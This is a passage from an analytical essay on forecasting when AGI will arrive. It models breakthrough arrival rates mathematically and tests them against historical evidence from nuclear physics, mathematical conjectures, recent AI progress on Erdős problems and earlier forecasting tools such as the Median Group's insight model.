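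These calculations assume that observers see only whether AGI has arrived. If they could also recognize and count the intermediate breakthroughs, they could estimate the rate of breakthroughs much sooner. Four breakthroughs in ten years would suggest a much earlier date for AGI than none in fifty, even though AGI has not arrived in either case.

### Working on several problems at once

A sequence is the right model if each breakthrough is necessary for the next. Researchers may instead work on the missing ideas in parallel, so that AGI arrives when they have found the last one. Suppose that the field divides into five teams, each with its own problem, and that a team with a fifth of the researchers needs an average of 50 years. The average time until all five have succeeded is

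50 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 114 years

At the start, the five teams together produce an average of one breakthrough every ten years, as in the running example. Each team stops searching once it succeeds, so the average wait for the next success grows from 10 years to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and finally 50, when only one team is left. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the time until all five succeed are about 50, 102 and 194 years.

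Working in parallel is slower here only because the successful teams stop. If their members could move to the remaining problems and be equally useful there, the combined rate would stay at one breakthrough per decade and the average would return to 50 years. The average wait could therefore differ by about six decades depending on whether, for example, a specialist in computer vision can help with long-term planning. If there were enough researchers for each team to average ten years on its own, the last of the five would succeed after about 23 years on average.

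Most plausible cases combine the two arrangements, as Cremer and Whittlestone's map did. If each ability takes exactly ten years, the map's three stages take 30 years. If each ability instead takes a random, exponentially distributed time averaging ten years, the total averages 43 years. The extra 13 years arise because the last stage ends only when the slowest of five teams has finished.

### When the arrival rate grows

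All of these results assume that breakthroughs come no faster in year 50 than in year 1. If the rate starts at λ and grows by a proportion g each year, the expected number of breakthroughs by year t is

λ × (e^(gt) − 1)/g

If breakthroughs start at one per decade and their rate grows 5% a year, the expected number reaches five in about year 25 instead of year 50. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles fall from 24, 47 and 80 years to 16, 24 and 32. Growth brings the late dates forward most, because the rate has had longer to rise, so the forecast becomes much narrower as well as earlier.

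*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how long a civilization lasts when many of its members could destroy it. If the number of such members grows by 1% a year, the median survival time falls from 600 years to about 190. The paper marks the point at which this number has grown a million-fold, as a warning not to trust exponential growth too far. A breakthrough arrival rate growing by 5% a year would take 276 years to grow that much.

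Growth in the rate of breakthroughs can even remove the heavy tail of very long waits. If the starting rate is as uncertain as before but grows by 5% a year, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles fall from 6, 50 and 450 years to about 5, 25 and 63, and the mean falls from infinity to 31 years. A forecaster who doesn't know the rate and still thinks the wait could well last centuries therefore has to assume that research will not keep speeding up.

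That belief can be uncertain. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied a model in which AI does the research that improves AI. Each improvement multiplies capability, and the next arrives after an exponential wait at a rate proportional to a power of current capability. If that power is positive, the waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many improvements happen in a finite time, which they call an explosion. They proved that if the power is uncertain and might be very close to zero, the probability that the explosion has not happened by year t falls only in proportion to 1/t. The average wait is then infinite even though the explosion is certain. The distribution 1/(1 + t/50) has a tail of the same form, so uncertainty about acceleration can bring back the heavy tail that acceleration removed. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations,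 not forecasts of AI.

The spread also depends on what makes research speed up. In the 5% example, research speeds up every year whether or not anyone has a breakthrough, so a long unlucky stretch gradually becomes less likely to continue. In a model like that of Li and colleagues, only a breakthrough raises the rate. Suppose that five breakthroughs are needed and each raises the rate by 25%. The average gaps are then 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 years, for a total of about 34. The relative spread is 47%, compared with slightly less for a constant rate and about a quarter when the rate grows 5% a year on its own. Nothing shortens the wait for the first breakthrough, so it makes up a larger share of the total as the later waits shrink.

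Rates can also fall if researchers find the easiest ideas first. In his essay *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet described a toy model where each possible finding has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another with the same amount of effort to spend, and each tries to have as much impact as possible. The early ones take the findings that offer the most impact for the least effort, leaving worse ones for later researchers. If the arrival rate in the running example fell by 1% a year, the percentiles would be about 28, 63 and 161 years, with a 3% chance that the fifth breakthrough would never come. If it fell by 5% a year, the expected number of future breakthroughs would be only two, and the chance of ever reaching five would be about 5%.

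### Independence, equal size and funding

The Erlang model assumes that one breakthrough's delay reveals nothing about the next one's. In practice, a loss of interest in AI could slow work on every problem together, and a shortage of computing power could do the same. The remedy is to let the waits be correlated. If every pair of waits has correlation c, the standard deviation of the total in the running example is

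10 × √(5 + 20c)

The standard deviation of the total wait for five breakthroughs rises from 22 years if the waits are uncorrelated to 39 years at a correlation of 0.5. At perfect correlation it is 50 years, the same as for a single breakthrough with the same expected total wait, because short waits never offset long ones. The unknown-rate model can produce such correlation, since a low rate makes every wait longer on average.

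The model also treats all breakthroughs as equally hard to find, but some are much harder than others. Suppose one of the five takes an average of 30 years and the other four take five years each. The average total is still 50 years, but the relative spread rises from 45% to 63%, about what two or three equal breakthroughs would give. Using a separate rate for each breakthrough fixes this, if the forecaster can estimate those rates. Li and colleagues proved a similar result for their accelerating model, where improvements of equal size make the date most predictable for a given average.

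Breakthroughs also differ in how much they accomplish. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, compared explosives by how many tree stumps a given weight could destroy. A weight of explosive that could destroy one stump in the year 800 could destroy more than three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later, after the first nuclear weapons. She estimated that leap at roughly 6,000 years of progress, though she called such jumps historical exceptions. A forecaster can allow for such jumps by giving each breakthrough a small chance of completing AGI on its own. If that chance is 5%, the chance of AGI in the first decade of the running example rises from 0.4% to about 5%.

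A harder problem is that people decide where one breakthrough ends and the next begins. A forecaster who counts deep learning as one breakthrough should model the wait for it as exponential, but one who counts it as five smaller insights in a row should use an Erlang distribution, which gives a much lower chance of an early arrival. Li and colleagues note that what counts as one idea is a modeling choice, and that the total wait for several exponential stages is generally not exponential. The model therefore works only if the forecaster counts breakthroughs by the same definition used to measure their rate. Someone who takes the number needed from Marcus's list and the rate from a history of major scientific revolutions mixes two different units.

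Finally, a constant rate ignores changes in funding. Measuring time in research effort instead of years corrects for this, because a year with twice the effort then counts for more. If doubling the number of researchers doubled the rate, a workforce that grew by 5% a year would produce the 25-year result above. But new researchers may duplicate others' work or be less productive than those already in the field. The median answer in AI Impacts' 2016 survey was that half as many researchers would have meant only 30% less progress. If that relationship holds in general, 5% annual growth in the workforce raises the arrival rate by only about 2.6% a year, and the expected number of breakthroughs reaches five in about year 32.

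## What the history of discovery says about arrival rates

Using the formulas for random arrivals requires a rate, and AI's own record is too short and too disputed to estimate one from, so forecasters have looked at how ideas arrived in other fields. The most popular evidence is a few stories about physicists and engineers who misjudged their own work.

### Rutherford, Wright and Fermi

In a speech on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed the hope of getting power from the transformation of atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* the next day, and later that day he thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a street near Russell Square in London. If one neutron could split a nucleus and release two more, each of those could split another nucleus, and the energy would multiply.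 Stuart Russell has remarked that an idea can refute an authority's claim of impossibility within hours. In *Human Compatible*, he uses the story to argue that nobody can predict sudden breakthroughs, so it is unsafe to assume that AGI is impossible or very distant.

The idea came within hours of the speech, but the first working chain reaction came more than nine years later, on 2 December 1942, according to ANS's *Anniversary*. Weart, a historian of physics, wrote that for over five of those years Szilard was the only person concentrating on these problems. According to an oral history recorded by Web of Stories, he first hoped to use beryllium, which has a loosely bound neutron, but his experiments failed. No one knew of an element that would work until uranium fission was discovered at the end of 1938. Ord (2022) divides the making of the atomic bomb into many steps, the easiest of which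 almost any major power could have managed in less than a year. The hardest took many years of scientific inquiry around the world or the largest industrial project ever undertaken.

The idea also depended on the discovery of the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified only in early 1932, in Rutherford's own laboratory (Badash 1986). Before that, the chance that someone would think of a neutron chain reaction in a given year was close to zero. A constant hazard rate would therefore poorly describe the wait for this idea, even though its exact date looks random.

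Rutherford's reasoning was better than the story suggests. According to a commentary in UnHerd, physicists had to fire so many protons to hit a single nucleus that they would put in far more energy than they got out. Szilard thought of a different method rather than finding a mistake in this reasoning. Experts at the time were also divided. The chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity, thought atomic power was possible.

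Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, collected similar cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He recalled that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a later book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, Fermi first answered "Nuts!" and turned out to mean that the probability of a chain reaction was 10%. About one in ten events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, so this case alone does not show that Fermi judged badly.

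Yudkowsky attributed the errors to how forecasters arrive at such dates. People who cannot see how to do something say it is fifty years away, he argued, and they feel the same way whether the real wait is fifty years or two. The date of a breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts know less than Fermi did. He acknowledged that people had also said flight was decades away when it really was.

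These cases show that a breakthrough can surprise even the people who are about to make it, but not how often this happens. Suppose researchers in a hundred fields each correctly expect a breakthrough to take fifty years on average, with the same chance of happening each year until it happens. About four of the fields will have their breakthrough within two years. People will remember those four cases, although none of the researchers made a mistake. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made the same point with a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up always expects to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds.

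Measuring how often experts are surprised requires collecting their forecasts in advance. Yudkowsky once did this on a small scale at a conference by asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. Only two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program must use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60%, and within months one reached about 70%, which was fast progress but did not refute the forecast.

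### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has a better record, because mathematicians write down their unsolved problems and usually know when someone has solved one. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study in which AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when people proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020.

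Many of the conjectures were still open, so nobody knew their full waiting times. Leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids this by counting each case for as long as anyone has observed it. Suppose a list has ten conjectures and one is solved after 20 years, leaving 9/10 open. Two others are still open but only 40 years old, so they drop out of the calculation at that age. If one of the remaining seven is then solved after 50 years, 6/7 of those are still open. The estimated share still open after 50 years is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%. Ignoring the two young conjectures would give 75%, and assuming that both will stay open until age 50 would give 80%.

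In the AI Impacts data, the share of conjectures still open at each age closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, an open conjecture has a constant chance of about 0.6% a year of being resolved (0.693 divided by 117), and the average wait is 169 years. A new conjecture would have about a 6% chance of being resolved within ten years and a 26% chance within fifty. About one in ten would still be open after 390 years.

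This is the hazard rate of a single problem. A field's arrival rate also depends on how many problems its members are working on. A field with 17 open problems of this kind would at first solve about one a decade, the rate assumed in the running example, while a field with only one would wait 169 years on average.

Bergal names several possible biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make waits look too short. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make waits look too long. Recently solved conjectures are probably also easier to remember, and the last hundred years of the curve contain few data points. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so the 117-year figure could be too high or too low.

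A close exponential fit also does not show that every conjecture has a constant hazard rate. Mathematicians tend to solve the easier conjectures first, so the hazard rate among those still open should fall with age. But the number of mathematicians has grown over the centuries, which should push the rate up. If the two effects roughly cancel, the rate will look constant until the amount of research changes.

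Conjectures are also unusually well defined. Mathematicians know exactly what would count as a proof or a counterexample, whereas AI researchers may not know how to state the problem they need to solve. Bergal therefore suggested using the data only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble those in mathematics.

### When several people make the same discovery

Another kind of evidence is discoveries that people made more than once. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. Some historians took such cases as a sign that discoveries become inevitable once a field is ready for them. From the late 1970s the psychologist Dean Simonton argued that chance explained the pattern better.

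In Simonton's model, each of many researchers has a small chance of making a given discovery, so the number who make it independently follows a Poisson distribution, like the number of breakthroughs per decade in the running example. If the average is one discoverer, more than a third of possible discoveries are made by no one, and discoveries made by two people are three times as common as those made by three. Historical lists of multiple discoveries roughly fit this pattern, and discoveries made by more than three people are rare. If discoveries were inevitable once a field was ready, more of them should have many discoverers.

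This supports the assumption that luck plays a large part in who makes a discovery and whether anyone makes it in a given period. It does not give an arrival rate, because Simonton's model describes how many people make each discovery, and a forecaster needs to know how many discoveries are made per year. The number of discoverers per discovery can follow a Poisson distribution even if the yearly number of discoveries rises or falls. The share of discoveries that nobody made has to come from the model, because they leave no historical record. Publication also hides some multiples, because researchers usually stop working on a problem when they learn that a rival has solved it.

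Simultaneous discoveries also show why a hazard rate can change abruptly. Two people are most likely to have the same idea at about the same time when both have just learned something that makes it possible. The discovery of the neutron did this for the nuclear chain reaction. A forecaster who averages over the decades before and after such an event gets a rate that is wrong for both periods.

### A few large jumps or many small steps

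Even a reliable arrival rate is of little use until forecasters agree on how much a typical breakthrough contributes. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this for more than a decade, starting when they shared a blog.

Hanson expects progress to come in many small steps. He told AI Impacts that citation counts for research papers are the best concrete measure of how unevenly progress comes. The most cited papers account for a fairly small fraction of all citations, and the pattern is about the same in every academic field. He also mentioned records of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the largest single improvements are a small part of the total. He thinks a big idea usually needs many smaller ones before it works, which smooths out progress even when the big idea comes suddenly.

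Citations may be a poor measure of how much an idea contributes. They depend on the length of reference lists and on whom researchers feel obliged to credit, and authors often stop citing an idea once it is standard in textbooks. The similarity between fields could reflect these citation habits. Hanson allowed that the unevenness of progress might differ between fields "in some more fundamental sense". The locomotive records avoid this problem because they measure performance.

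Yudkowsky expects a few deep insights to matter far more than the rest. His main example in the debate was human evolution, in which a brain built much like a chimpanzee's gained the ability to do science within a few million years. Someone replying to his essay on fire alarms added that humans did not evolve to do biochemistry or nuclear engineering, but gained those abilities as part of a more general one. This suggests that something like general intelligence exists and that a blind process could find it. Hanson reads the research on human uniqueness differently, and thinks language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain. He told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his view.

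Yudkowsky and Hanson also interpreted AlphaGo differently. Yudkowsky thought its use of fairly general techniques suggested that existing methods would go further than expected, whereas Deep Blue had mostly shown that chess was easier than people believed. Hanson agreed that AlphaGo was a jump, but no larger than others that had occurred occasionally in computer science over the previous seventy years.

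The size of the steps determines what a forecaster can conclude from partial progress. Suppose a field took sixty years to get halfway to its goal. If the whole distance consists of two equal steps, one remains, and the chance of taking it within the next five years is about 8%. If there are ten equal steps, five remain, and the chance of taking them all in that time is below 0.01%. This comparison is useful only if researchers can tell roughly how far they have come, as Hanson thinks they can.

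Yudkowsky wrote that after the next breakthrough, "we still won't know how many more breakthroughs are needed". This is close to the earlier geometric model, in which passing a milestone does not shorten the expected wait.

Katja Grace looked for direct evidence in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a MIRI report on problems such as factoring large numbers, playing chess and simulating physics. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Most of the improvement was incremental, so progress looked fairly smooth from year to year. This fits Hanson's view, although the data were often noisy.

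Later work on language models suggests that progress that looks smooth can include a large jump. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without individual improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computation. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings gave a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements together reduced computation by a factor of only 7.9.

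The team then compared the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which processes a whole passage at once. They tested both at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated the following contributions.

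| Source of the gain | Efficiency gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division of the budget between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Together** | **About 3,360 times** | **100%** |

Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress had been "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Even if many small improvements account for the whole difference, the first two rows would make up about 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

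These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose models had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). A small error in the measured trend could greatly change the result for 2023. Other researchers have spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The team also didn't run its own experiments on better training data.

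If the extrapolation is roughly right, it weakens the evidence from performance curves. Training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the transformer's advantage grew with them. One idea from 2017 could therefore produce years of apparently steady progress. Locomotives might likewise have improved smoothly because engineers slowly exploited a few large ideas. Smooth improvement is compatible with both views about the size of the ideas behind it.

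Arrival rates also become harder to measure from improvements in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues showed that a series of increasingly large modern transformers can seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but show no improvement when compared with standard transformers. The 63% can appear even if no one invents anything during the series. Researchers may also fail to recognize a breakthrough when it arrives, because an idea that matters enormously at large scale can look ordinary in a small experiment.

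### Open problems after AI

Mathematics offers a recent test of whether a historical rate lasts. In 2025 and 2026 people began using AI systems on open problems, many of them from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects questions posed by Paul Erdős. Companies have an interest in announcing successes, so the table groups the results by who had checked them as of August 2026. It draws on Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* and, for the first row, the same magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

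| Result | Date | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that an optimization method of Yurii Nesterov's converges, open for 42 years | October 2025 | The mathematician Ernest Ryu, who developed it with ChatGPT |
| Erdős problem 333 | December 2025 | A website user found that Erdős had resolved it by 1977 |
| Erdős problem 728 | January 2026 | Proof-checking software, and nobody found an earlier proof |
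| Erdős problem 1196 | May 2026 | Terence Tao and other mathematicians, in a joint paper |
| Unit distance problem, open for 80 years | May 2026 | Nine mathematicians, in a companion paper |
| Nine of 353 open Erdős problems | May 2026 | Google DeepMind's own announcement |
| Ten further advances, including three Erdős problems | August 2026 | OpenAI's own announcement |

The unit distance result is the strongest. Erdős made a conjecture in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, and most mathematicians thought he was right. An unreleased OpenAI model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem to find a counterexample. Tim Gowers, one of the nine who examined it, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

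One such success does not refute a constant hazard rate of 0.6% a year, because at that rate 62% of conjectures are still open after 80 years and any of them could be solved the following year. Testing the rate requires counting failures as well as successes. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI's successes were scattered "among a big sea of unreported failures". He and three colleagues did report their failures when they tried DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. In a contest called First Proof, AI systems with varying amounts of human help solved over half of ten research questions in a week.

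DeepMind solved nine of 353 Erdős problems. At 0.6% a year, the rate for the conjectures on Wikipedia, mathematicians would take more than four years to solve that many. But those conjectures are famous, while many of Erdős's problems were obscure. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom's website changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI solutions became common. The site listed fewer than 1,000 problems, so the rate was at least 6.7% a year, over ten times the rate for the famous conjectures. At that rate, mathematicians would solve nine of 353 problems in less than five months.

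Some of those 111 changes only recorded proofs that people had found years earlier. AI searches also turn up old solutions. When another DeepMind team ran its Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom had labeled open, the model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Counting all 13 as new discoveries would have overestimated the rate more than threefold.

The published counts therefore do not give a reliable new hazard rate, but they show why the old one may not last. A hazard rate depends on how often people try a problem and how likely each attempt is to succeed, and AI has changed at least the first. DeepMind said its solutions cost a few hundred dollars per problem, and one of Tao's colleagues estimated that an expert might have needed a few months for any one of the AlphaEvolve results, which took the team a day or two. Many of these problems had probably stayed open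 because few people had worked on them, though that does not explain the unit distance problem, which was well known.

The solutions have not arrived independently either. Within days of the unit distance result, mathematicians used related techniques on other problems, and four of them, including Bloom, disproved one version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve them because he sees no point now that AI can. The rate at which humans solve these problems is therefore changing too, and it will become harder to observe.

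Extrapolating the recent pace would be equally risky, because AI systems are likely to solve the easiest problems first. Bloom hoped from the start that his website would eventually be left with a core of difficult ones. Forecasters who apply an arrival rate from the history of mathematics to AGI assume that the people looking for the missing ideas, and their tools, will stay much the same until the ideas are found, which is a strong assumption if the wait is a century or more.

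## Two forecasting tools built before 2020

Before 2020, two groups built interactive tools for combining a forecaster's chosen rates and probabilities. The Uncertain Future, a website from 2009, covered many influences on AI, from computer hardware to nuclear war. The Median Group's 2018 model covered only ideas and took its rate of discovery from the history of AI, although people dispute what that history contains.

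### The Uncertain Future

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented the website on behalf of MIRI in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. They were dissatisfied with the two usual ways to forecast AI, which were extrapolating a single trend and describing one future in detail. Extrapolation can fail when the conditions behind the trend change. With detailed scenarios, psychologists have found that even experts put too much confidence in one that is easy to picture. The best-known futurists each concentrated on a single scenario, and they often contradicted one another with equal confidence.

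Users of the site entered one probability distribution for how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue, and another for how much computation it takes to model the brain. They also estimated the risk of nuclear war or another major disruption, and could allow for technology that speeds up science by making researchers more intelligent. The site listed the views of relevant experts next to each entry, so a user who knew a lot about AI but nothing about nuclear risk could adopt the experts' figure for nuclear risk. Two users who disagreed about AI could compare their entries to find which one caused the disagreement.

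The site combined the entries with a continuous-time Bayes net, a network in which each variable changes at a rate that depends on the current state of the variables that influence it. For example, a nuclear war could reduce the rate at which hardware improves. The developers fixed the structure of the network, and the users supplied the numbers.

Rayhawk and colleagues expected wide forecasts because the uncertainties compound. An invented example with only two components shows how. Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and a user is unsure whether this will continue or slow to one doubling per decade after 20 years. The user is also unsure how much cheaper computation must become before anyone can afford to model a brain. The table gives the wait in years for each combination.

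| Improvement needed | Doublings | Trend continues | Trend slows after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| A millionfold | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| A billionfold | 30 | 60 | 220 |

If the three requirements are equally likely and a slowdown has even odds, all six combinations are equally likely. A user who considered only one scenario might choose the middle requirement and a continuing trend, and predict hardware in 40 years. That scenario has only a one in six chance of being right, and the possible waits range from 20 to 220 years. Rayhawk and colleagues found that many users gave their main scenario less than half of the total probability.

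The components that Rayhawk and colleagues described in the paper do not include a distribution for missing ideas. The closest is the technology for making researchers more intelligent, which would affect how quickly they find ideas but not how many they need. Leaving out a component amounts to assuming that it will cause no delay, which can change the forecast a great deal. In the example, hardware has a 50% chance of being sufficient within 40 years. If AGI also needs five breakthroughs that arrive at random once a decade on average, there is a 37% chance that all five will arrive in that time. The chance of AGI within 40 years then falls to 19%, assuming that hardware and ideas advance independently.

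The site's forecasts also depended on how well people could judge each component. A user who is too optimistic about technology in general will probably enter optimistic figures for every component, so the errors will add up instead of canceling out. Rayhawk and colleagues called the site an early trial with many simplifications, and hoped to build a platform where others could add components and historical data.

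### The Median Group's list of insights

The Median Group tried to supply historical data on ideas. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* (2020), it formed around early 2018 as a nonprofit to research global catastrophic risks, and its members included two former MIRI researchers. The group assumed in its model that AI progresses by accumulating insights, which it defined as fundamental advances in understanding that improve a system's capabilities without using more resources. It argued that computing power is finite and expensive, and that allocating it more carefully would not be enough to keep AI advancing unless computing changed radically.

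The group also considered another view, and in the same year it published a very rough model of whether developers could soon train an AGI with deep reinforcement learning, the technique behind DeepMind's Atari program. The model's result depended partly on how much harder real life is than Go, which the group found difficult to estimate.

For the insight model, the group compiled a list of major technical insights in the history of AI and who discovered each one. The list was meant to include every conceptual breakthrough above a certain level of significance. *More Insight Timelines*, a forum post that proposed similar lists for other fields, noted that the list went back as far as China's Han Dynasty, which ended in 220 CE. A list can begin that early because AI depends on mathematics much older than computers.

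According to a review of AI forecasts by the research organization Epoch AI, the group estimated the rate of discovery by counting insights at least as significant as long short-term memory (LSTM). Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published this network design, which Gundlach and colleagues compared with the transformer, in 1997. Earlier networks that processed a sequence one item at a time had trouble learning connections between distant items, because the training signal tended to fade as it passed back through the steps. The LSTM added a memory cell, with gates that learned what to store in it and when to use it.

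An example like the LSTM gives people something to compare other ideas with, but its significance changed over time. It became central to commercial speech recognition and translation only in the 2010s, and then transformers largely replaced it in language processing. Someone using the same example to compile the list in 2000 might have set a lower bar than someone compiling it in 2016.

### From the list to a forecast

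The Median Group fitted a straight line to the number of insights found since 1945, so it assumed a constant rate of discovery. The forecast then depends on the share of necessary insights that researchers have already found. In 2018 the group described its model as calculating a completion time from a guess at this percentage.

Suppose the insights found so far were discovered at a steady rate over the 75 years from 1945 to 2020. If they are half of those required for AGI, finding the rest at the same rate will take another 75 years. If they are a quarter, it will take 225 years, and if they are 90%, about eight. AI Impacts applied the same naive extrapolation to Hanson's survey, but this version measures progress in insights and covers 75 years instead of 20.

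Few people could defend an exact percentage, so users can enter a probability distribution for it. They can specify their own or use a Pareto distribution, which economists often use for wealth because it allows for many small fortunes and a few enormous ones. In this model, it allows for the possibility that AGI needs vastly more insights than anyone has found. The chance that the total number needed is more than x times the number already found is

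x^(−α)

for any x of at least 1. The parameter α (alpha) controls how quickly the probability falls as x grows, so a low α means a greater chance that most of the work remains.

If discovery continues at the same pace, then after t more years researchers will have (75 + t)/75 times as many insights as they have now. AGI will still be missing if it needs more than that, so the chance of no AGI after t years is

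P(T > t) = (75/(75 + t))^α

The percentiles follow from this formula. The 10th percentile, for example, is the year when the chance of no AGI has fallen to 90%. The next table shows illustrative results for three values of α, with the waits in years.

| α | Median share already found | Chance that over half are found | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 8 | 75 | 675 |
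| 0.5 | 25% | 29% | 18 | 225 | 7,425 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 39 | 1,125 | About 750,000 |

When α is 1, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which is one natural way to express complete ignorance. The resulting formula, 75/(75 + t), has the same form as the earlier one for a forecaster who did not know the rate of breakthroughs, but here the rate is fixed and the number of insights needed is unknown. In the earlier examples, uncertainty about the number had little effect on the late dates because very large numbers were impossible or extremely unlikely. A Pareto distribution gives real probability to AGI needing ten or a hundred times as many insights as researchers have found, so it produces a heavy tail even when the rate is known.

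### How the prior determines the result

Epoch AI summarized the model's forecast as a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. In this summary, the 10th percentile is 2060 and the median is after the year 3000. Epoch estimated some of the figures in its review by fitting a gamma distribution to the values it knew, so the summary may not exactly match the model's own output. The table compares the summary with the formula, starting from 2020.

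| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's summary | 4% | 8% | 15% | 2060 | After 3000 |
| α = 1 | 12% | 29% | 52% | 2028 | 2095 |
| α = 0.5 | 6% | 15% | 30% | 2038 | 2245 |
| α = 0.25 | 3% | 8% | 17% | 2059 | 3145 |

An α of about 0.25 nearly reproduces Epoch's figures, although a different prior could give similar ones. That value implies an even chance that researchers have found less than about 6% of the insights they need, and almost a one in three chance that they have found less than 1%. A list of past insights can't support such pessimism, because it contains only what people have found. With an α of 1, the same history gives a median of 2095, more than a thousand years earlier.

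The history contributes little to any of these forecasts. If the line starts from zero in 1945, researchers in 2020 have 75 years' worth of insights whether they found one a year or ten. The rate cancels out, and the only historical fact left in the formula is the age of the field. The list matters if it shows that discovery was not steady, or if a forecaster also counts the insights from before 1945. If these made up a fifth of the total, researchers would have about 94 years' worth at the modern rate, and every wait in the first table would be 25% longer.

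The forecast avoids the problem that made lists like Marcus's hard to count. Splitting every insight in two would double both the number found and the rate, leaving the forecast unchanged. It would also stay the same if the list missed half the insights in every period. The forecaster only has to say what share of the total ideas are still missing, not how many. But that share is no easier to observe than the number, and the model provides no way to measure it.

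The Pareto prior also produces the Lindy effect. With an α of 1, the median wait in 2020 is 75 years. After another 75 years of steady discovery without AGI, the median remaining wait would be 150 years, because each insight that fails to complete AGI counts as evidence that AGI needs more insights. The prior ignores other evidence about the remaining distance, such as a researcher seeing systems acquire one missing ability after another.

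Users who have such evidence can enter their own distribution, and the resulting forecast may not be flat. If a user is certain that researchers have found between 50 and 90% of the necessary insights, the forecast falls entirely between 8 and 75 years. If the user is certain that the share is between 5 and 10%, it falls between 675 and 1,425 years.

### What people remember

The list could still mislead forecasters about whether discovery has been steady, because people tend to remember recent work and famous demonstrations. In *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML*, a forum user asked for important developments from the whole history of AI, whether new theories or notable applications. The replies named eight. Four appeared between 2012 and 2019: the image-recognition network AlexNet, the language model GPT-2, and the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Only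 one, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, dates from the 1950s. Someone suggested merging AlphaZero with AlphaGo, which would have left seven.

These were quick answers to an informal question. The Median Group searched much more systematically, but it would still have found ideas more easily if they later became famous. Suppose researchers made 40 major discoveries in each half of the period since 1945, but people have forgotten half of the early ones. The list would then contain 20 early discoveries and 40 later ones, and the rate would seem to have doubled.

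The list can also undercount recent discoveries, because many ideas look ordinary until someone uses them at a large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with transformers suggest. Suppose researchers made 20 major discoveries in the first half of the period and 40 in the second, but nobody has yet recognized the importance of half the recent ones. The list would show 20 in each half, and a straight line would fit it well even though the true rate had doubled. A good linear fit is therefore only weak evidence of a constant rate.

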